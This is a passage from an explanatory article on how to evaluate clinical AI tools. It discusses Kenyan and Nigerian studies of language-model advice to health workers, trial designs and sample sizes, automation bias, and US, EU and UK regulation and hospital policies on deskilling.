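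With so few failures, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the rate in the comparison group was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for. They had optimistically assumed that the tool would halve that rate. A smaller benefit could still be worthwhile at this price. If the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in model fees, and Penda, with 400,000 visits a year, would have about 2,000 fewer failures annually.

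Clinicians could also have reduced the benefit by ignoring advice. During the first study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, where the alerts were hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had flagged the danger. Following the advice might occasionally save a life, but these cases can't establish how often. Coaching got clinicians to resolve more alerts in the first study, and the trial added no incentives of that kind. But even with coaching, the first study found no clear improvement in how patients felt either.

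The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and the panel judged diagnoses and treatment plans by reading that record. The best test of this comes from Nigeria, where Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two clinics write a plan for each of 660 patients, get feedback from a language model and revise the plan (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). A physician then examined and treated the same patient and, in most cases, rated both plans without being told which was the revision.

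The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. With the feedback, slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but more included useless tests. Yet the health workers said the feedback had improved care for 95% of patients.

For 59 of the patients, outside doctors also rated the plans from the written records alone. They reported errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined those same patients reported a drop in errors of only 3.6 percentage points. The outside doctors could have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where more aggressive treatment may help patients years later. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked patients whose plans the physicians rated as especially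 harmful or as substantially changed by the feedback.

Laboratory tests, which are harder to dispute, showed that about 11% of the patients the researchers checked for anaemia had it. The health workers failed to order a test for nearly all of those with anaemia, with or without the feedback. The feedback increased the share of patients for whom they ordered an unnecessary anaemia test from 8% to 13%. As in Kenya, they were poor at choosing between suggestions. They followed about a third, and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

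The evidence is strongest that most patients recover anyway and that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Ratings of the notes probably also exaggerated how much care improved, given the Nigerian results and the lack of progress on fever and blood pressure in Kenya. Officers clearly left good advice unused, but nobody has measured how much that harmed patients. A more capable model than GPT-4o might give more useful advice. But the panel already considered 92% of GPT-4o's advice safe, so safer advice alone would make little difference if officers kept using only parts of it.

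### What a larger trial could settle

Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A trial of that size could show whether the 23% reduction is real. It might also detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which totaled only 14 with the tool and 17 without it. To explain a disappointing result, the trial would also need to vary how clinics encouraged officers to use the advice.

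More patients wouldn't fix the outcome measure either. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home and his cold had cleared up, he might well have counted as a treatment success. Patients' behaviour can also make the measure misleading. In the first study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. A tool that prevents needless prescriptions could therefore lead some patients to return to a clinic, which would look like a failure of the tool. A smaller study that followed patients with chronic or potentially serious conditions for longer might reveal more than another large trial of patients who mostly have coughs and fevers.

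## Testing a tool together with its users

Most tools will never get a trial of 139,000 people. Smaller, cheaper tests can still show a lot about how clinicians use a tool, but each misses part of their behaviour.

### Tests that can't affect patients

The easiest test runs a model on old records and measures its standalone accuracy. This doesn't measure what clinicians do in response to the output. It can also credit the model for suspicions clinicians already had, as in the sepsis studies. For a model that should warn clinicians before they notice a problem, Yang and colleagues recommend counting only predictions made before some recorded sign that they had noticed. A written note of concern can come early, but clinicians don't always write one. A treatment order has a clearer time but usually comes late, so researchers should repeat the analysis with several signs.

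To show that a model detected a change before clinicians did, researchers also need an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable. In Yang and colleagues' example, reviewers look at records from the third day after pancreatic surgery, limited to what was available by 6 a.m. They judge whether each patient's recovery has gone off course without knowing who later had complications.

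In silent mode, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the output. This can reveal broken data feeds and show how many alerts staff would have to handle. It also measures accuracy before the tool has changed anyone's treatment. But it can't show whether clinicians would notice the alerts, believe them or act on them.

In a reader study, clinicians judge stored cases with and without the tool. Researchers can measure how often the clinicians end up right when the tool's advice is right and when it is wrong, especially if they plant errors in the advice. But participants know they are in a study and usually have the tool already open, so the study can't show whether they would use it on a busy day, or still check its advice after a year.

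### Tests with real patients

In an early live evaluation, a few clinicians use the tool with real patients while researchers observe and interview them. This is how researchers learned that nurses in Thailand were discouraging some patients from eye screening. Such studies are too small to measure effects on health. They can also miss later neglect of the tool, because the first users are often enthusiasts with a research team on hand to help.

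A before-and-after study covers a whole service, including clinicians who ignore the tool. But it can't separate clinicians' response to the tool from other changes in staff, patients or season. Comparing the before-and-after change with that at hospitals that didn't get the tool removes some of this uncertainty.

A stepped-wedge trial, such as SCREEN, stops managers from giving the tool to the keenest wards first, but its result depends on the adjustment for trends over time. The design is also poor at detecting habits that take a year to form. Every ward eventually gets the tool, so few or no wards may be left without it by the time the first wards have used it for a year.

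A cluster-randomised trial with a permanent comparison group avoids that problem and gives the most trustworthy estimate of the overall effect, but it doesn't explain the result on its own. If patients do no better, clinicians may have ignored good advice, followed bad advice or had patients who would have recovered anyway. Most trials also end too soon to detect a slow loss of skill.

### Whether to randomise patients or clinicians

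When researchers randomise individual patients, clinicians can apply what they learn from the tool to patients in the comparison group. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without the tool and 1.6% with it. If half of the benefit reaches the comparison group, that group's failure rate falls to 1.8%. The trial then measures a benefit of 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4, and enrolling more patients won't correct the error.

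The bias can also be in the opposite direction if clinicians lose skill and do worse without the tool, as Budzyń and colleagues suggested for colonoscopy.

Randomising clinicians largely avoids both problems, because those in the comparison group never use the tool. If clinicians in the same clinic teach each other or share a waiting list, randomising whole clinics is safer. But a trial has far fewer clinicians or clinics than patients, so the groups are more likely to differ by chance.

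### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

When a hospital acts on every score at or above a threshold, researchers can estimate the effect of that action using regression discontinuity. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, patients at 10.1% and 9.9% are almost identical, but the clinic refers only the first group. A sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably an effect of the referral. This works only if staff follow the rule and can't move a patient across the threshold, for example by repeating a blood pressure reading. The method measures the effect only for patients near the threshold.

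A less obvious weakness is that clinicians may pay less attention to patients the model hasn't flagged. Suppose 10% of patients near the threshold would die without the tool. With it, 9% of those just above the threshold die because staff respond to the flag, and 11% of those just below it die because staff take the missing flag as reassurance. The method shows a benefit of two percentage points, but if the two groups are the same size, the tool hasn't reduced deaths overall.

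Updating the model causes another problem, because one patient's outcome can change the model or the threshold and so affect the next patient's treatment. The standard method assumes that patients don't affect each other. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this by calculating the scores each patient would have received at different stages of the model and threshold, then comparing treated and untreated patients with similar sets of scores.

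They tested the method on a simulated heart-disease prevention programme that could take 30% of patients. The programme first referred everyone with a ten-year risk above 10%, then adjusted this threshold after every 100 patients until it settled at about 18%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 19.3 to 28.8). The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points. To use this method, a hospital would need to be able to reconstruct the scores from every past version of its model.

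### Random holdouts after rollout

After introducing a tool, a health service can keep hiding its output for a small random share of clinicians or sessions. This holdout can show whether the tool still helps after updates and staff changes. It also provides records that the tool hasn't influenced, which developers need for retraining.

If Penda hid the output in 5% of a year's visits, it could compare those 20,000 visits with the other 380,000. The comparison would be about as precise as a trial with 38,000 visits in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. But Penda would need to get outcomes from routine records, since phoning every patient would be expensive.

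Lost skill can also bias a holdout in the tool's favour, so the service has to compare how clinicians perform in the sessions without the tool with how they performed before they started using it. A holdout becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the tool prevents serious harm.

### What to measure besides accuracy

| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
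| Decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong | Run the tool in both groups but hide its output in one; have experts settle the correct answer for a sample | Harm from bad advice that the average conceals |
| Use over time | Log when each clinician opens, follows or dismisses the output | Neglect, or agreement without checking |
| Referrals and tests | Count them for all patients, with attendance and waiting times | False alarms that take appointments from sick patients |
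| Workload | Record time per case and the number of alerts, including for staff further along | Work that has moved to someone else |
| Unaided performance | Test clinicians without the tool before it arrives and at regular intervals | Deskilling or never-skilling |

Running the tool in both groups, but showing its advice to only one, lets researchers compare how clinicians do with and without the advice in cases where it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases in each group. Clinicians who can't see the advice get 350 of those 500 right, while those who can see it get only 250 right, so the bad advice has caused 100 extra errors. If good advice prevents 380 errors in the other 9,500 cases, the tool prevents 280 errors overall, but the 100 extra errors are a strong reason to improve how clinicians deal with its mistakes.

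### How many patients a trial needs

A common formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power). Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6% takes about 17,300 patients per group.

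That assumes unrelated patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra one adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity, and a value of 0.01 means that about 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician, a trial that randomises clinicians needs 1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89 times as many patients, or about 32,700 per group. (Mateen's figure of 139,000 for both groups is about twice as high. Assuming a fall to 1.7% instead of 1.6% would account for most of the difference.)

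Randomising patients loses its advantage in sample size if clinicians carry the benefit over to the comparison group. If half the benefit carries over, as in the earlier example, the trial needs about 65,600 patients per group.

Adding patients can't make up for having too few clinicians. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients provide no more information than 100 unrelated patients, no matter how many there are. The trial would therefore need more than 170 clinicians per group, however long it ran, while the Kenyan trial had about 50.

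### Are trials too slow?

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues share Balcarcel's worry that trials are too slow for models that change quickly, and add that trials are often too expensive and rigid.

Judging by the sample-size example, recruiting patients need not take long. The example requires about 65,400 visits across both groups, and Penda's clinics have that many in two months. Finding about 730 clinicians and following up all their patients would be harder. Recruiting patients faster also doesn't help much when outcomes take years to appear, as with the interval cancers in MASAI.

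A platform trial can save time by running continuously, adding new versions of a tool and dropping old ones. Testing three versions in separate trials takes six groups, while a platform trial with a shared comparison group needs only four. But small improvements between versions would still be hard to detect. Showing that a new version lowers treatment failure from 1.6% to 1.5% would take about 240,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering.

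Trials that measure process outcomes, such as the share of correct treatment decisions, need far fewer patients. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 per group, or 2,800 with the same clustering as before. But clinicians often differ more in their decisions than in their patients' outcomes, and an intracluster correlation of 0.05 would raise the number to about 8,000. The greater risk is that measured decisions improve while patients do no better, which may have happened in Kenya.

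Randomised rollout is often the most practical option. A health service that can't train everyone or install every device at once has to choose who goes first, and choosing at random adds little to the cost. The Veterans Health Administration rolled out its colonoscopy software this way. A trial can remain useful after the tool is updated if the update doesn't change what limited the tool, such as a shortage of appointments.

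The objection is therefore a good reason not to run a large trial of every update, but a weaker reason to introduce a tool without any randomised comparison, especially if the first version could seriously harm patients.

### When software acts alone

Some software gives a result without a clinician interpreting it, as the AI eye examination in the ACCESS trial did. Reliance then drops out of the formula for team accuracy, which equals the software's standalone accuracy. A large accuracy test on representative patients may be enough to show that such a tool makes correct diagnoses, and a reader study would add nothing.

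People take the photographs, decide whom to test and treat the patients afterwards, so accuracy figures can't predict how many flagged patients will see a specialist. Software that clears the easy cases also changes the work of the clinicians who receive the rest.

A model's accuracy also can't justify a treatment decision by itself. A program that automatically withheld radiotherapy based on the survival model would do the same harm as doctors who followed the model. Choosing treatments safely requires a trial or prediction under intervention.

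Another objection concerns responsibility. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports on an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment. They say someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, and that software can't do this however accurate it becomes. Their argument still leaves room for software to work alone on narrow diagnostic tasks.

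### What US rules require

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can ask for clinical data, and for some categories it requires evidence that readers perform better with the software. It doesn't normally require a trial that measures patients' outcomes.

Some decision-support software doesn't count as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions Congress set. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

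The FDA addresses automation bias in the last condition. Tools for urgent decisions can't meet it, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. A program that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from ordinary measurements may not need FDA review. Sepsis alerts would probably count as devices for the same reason. The guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004, to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias, though the more recent pathology experiment also suggests this.

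Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that it lets more software avoid device status, partly because the FDA removed automation bias and urgency from its discussion of one of the four conditions for avoiding that status. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulation. Covington is more accurate about urgent tools, because software must meet all four conditions and both considerations still appear under the fourth. But the FDA did relax its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, and now says it won't enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

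A language model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results could therefore reach US clinicians without FDA review. This relies heavily on clinicians' ability to check the model's reasoning, and the experiments with heatmaps and CORA's citations give little reason for confidence in that ability. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for the advice, but it doesn't routinely require an experiment that gives clinicians wrong advice.

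### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must supply such systems so that those people can understand the system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often people over-rely on a system.

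Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this approach puts too much responsibility on providers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. In the experiments, general warnings about AI's pitfalls didn't significantly reduce radiologists' errors, which is another reason for doubt.

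These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same law softened the duty on staff training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

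Medical devices may never come fully under Article 14. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says these devices remain in the high-risk group after this year's changes. But Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal that would move them to another part of the Act, where the high-risk duties apply only if the Commission adopts further rules. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

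In Great Britain, AI software that counts as a medical device comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, publishes an evidence framework for digital tools, with higher standards for riskier tools. NICE can recommend using a promising tool for a limited time while the missing evidence is collected, which would be a natural opportunity for a randomised rollout.

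### Reporting standards and missing evidence

Three reporting standards help readers judge published studies. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. DECIDE-AI covers early live evaluations, including how people used the tool, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should describe how clinicians interacted with the AI and what skills they needed, and report any analysis of its errors. None of these standards requires a developer to run a trial, and a retrospective study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully without involving any clinicians.

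Few products have the evidence that these tests could provide. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of AI tools authorised by the FDA lack prospective surveillance, meaning planned monitoring after release. That figure doesn't show how many had a prospective study before release. In Europe, Antonissen and colleagues counted radiology products and also found large gaps in the evidence.

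### What hospitals do to protect skills

Much of the responsibility therefore falls on hospitals. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that hospital leaders may not know how to evaluate a product's claims, govern it over time or prepare staff to use it. Some health systems have set up their own checks, such as Duke Health's programme, which builds evaluation, oversight and continuing monitoring into the system's operations (Duke-Margolis, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a health system that gave radiologists a training period and a say in the workflow before it switched on X-ray software at three hospitals.

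*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to do a task without AI before they use a tool for it (DistilINFO, *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*). Banner Health, a US health system, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*).

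Brooklyn's rule could help prevent never-skilling, because it is meant to ensure that people learn a task before using a tool for it. It does less to prevent deskilling unless the hospital tests clinicians again later. Those later tests need enough cases to be informative. A clinician whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score from 69% to 91% on a test of 50 cases, so one poor result proves little. Averaging the results of 50 clinicians would narrow the margin to about two percentage points, enough to detect a general decline. There is no good evidence yet that any of these hospital policies preserves skill.

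Hospitals also have to decide which skills are worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls similar fears that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. A hospital can't assume that AI will also reduce the need for older skills, so until a tool has a dependable backup, staff need to be able to work without it.
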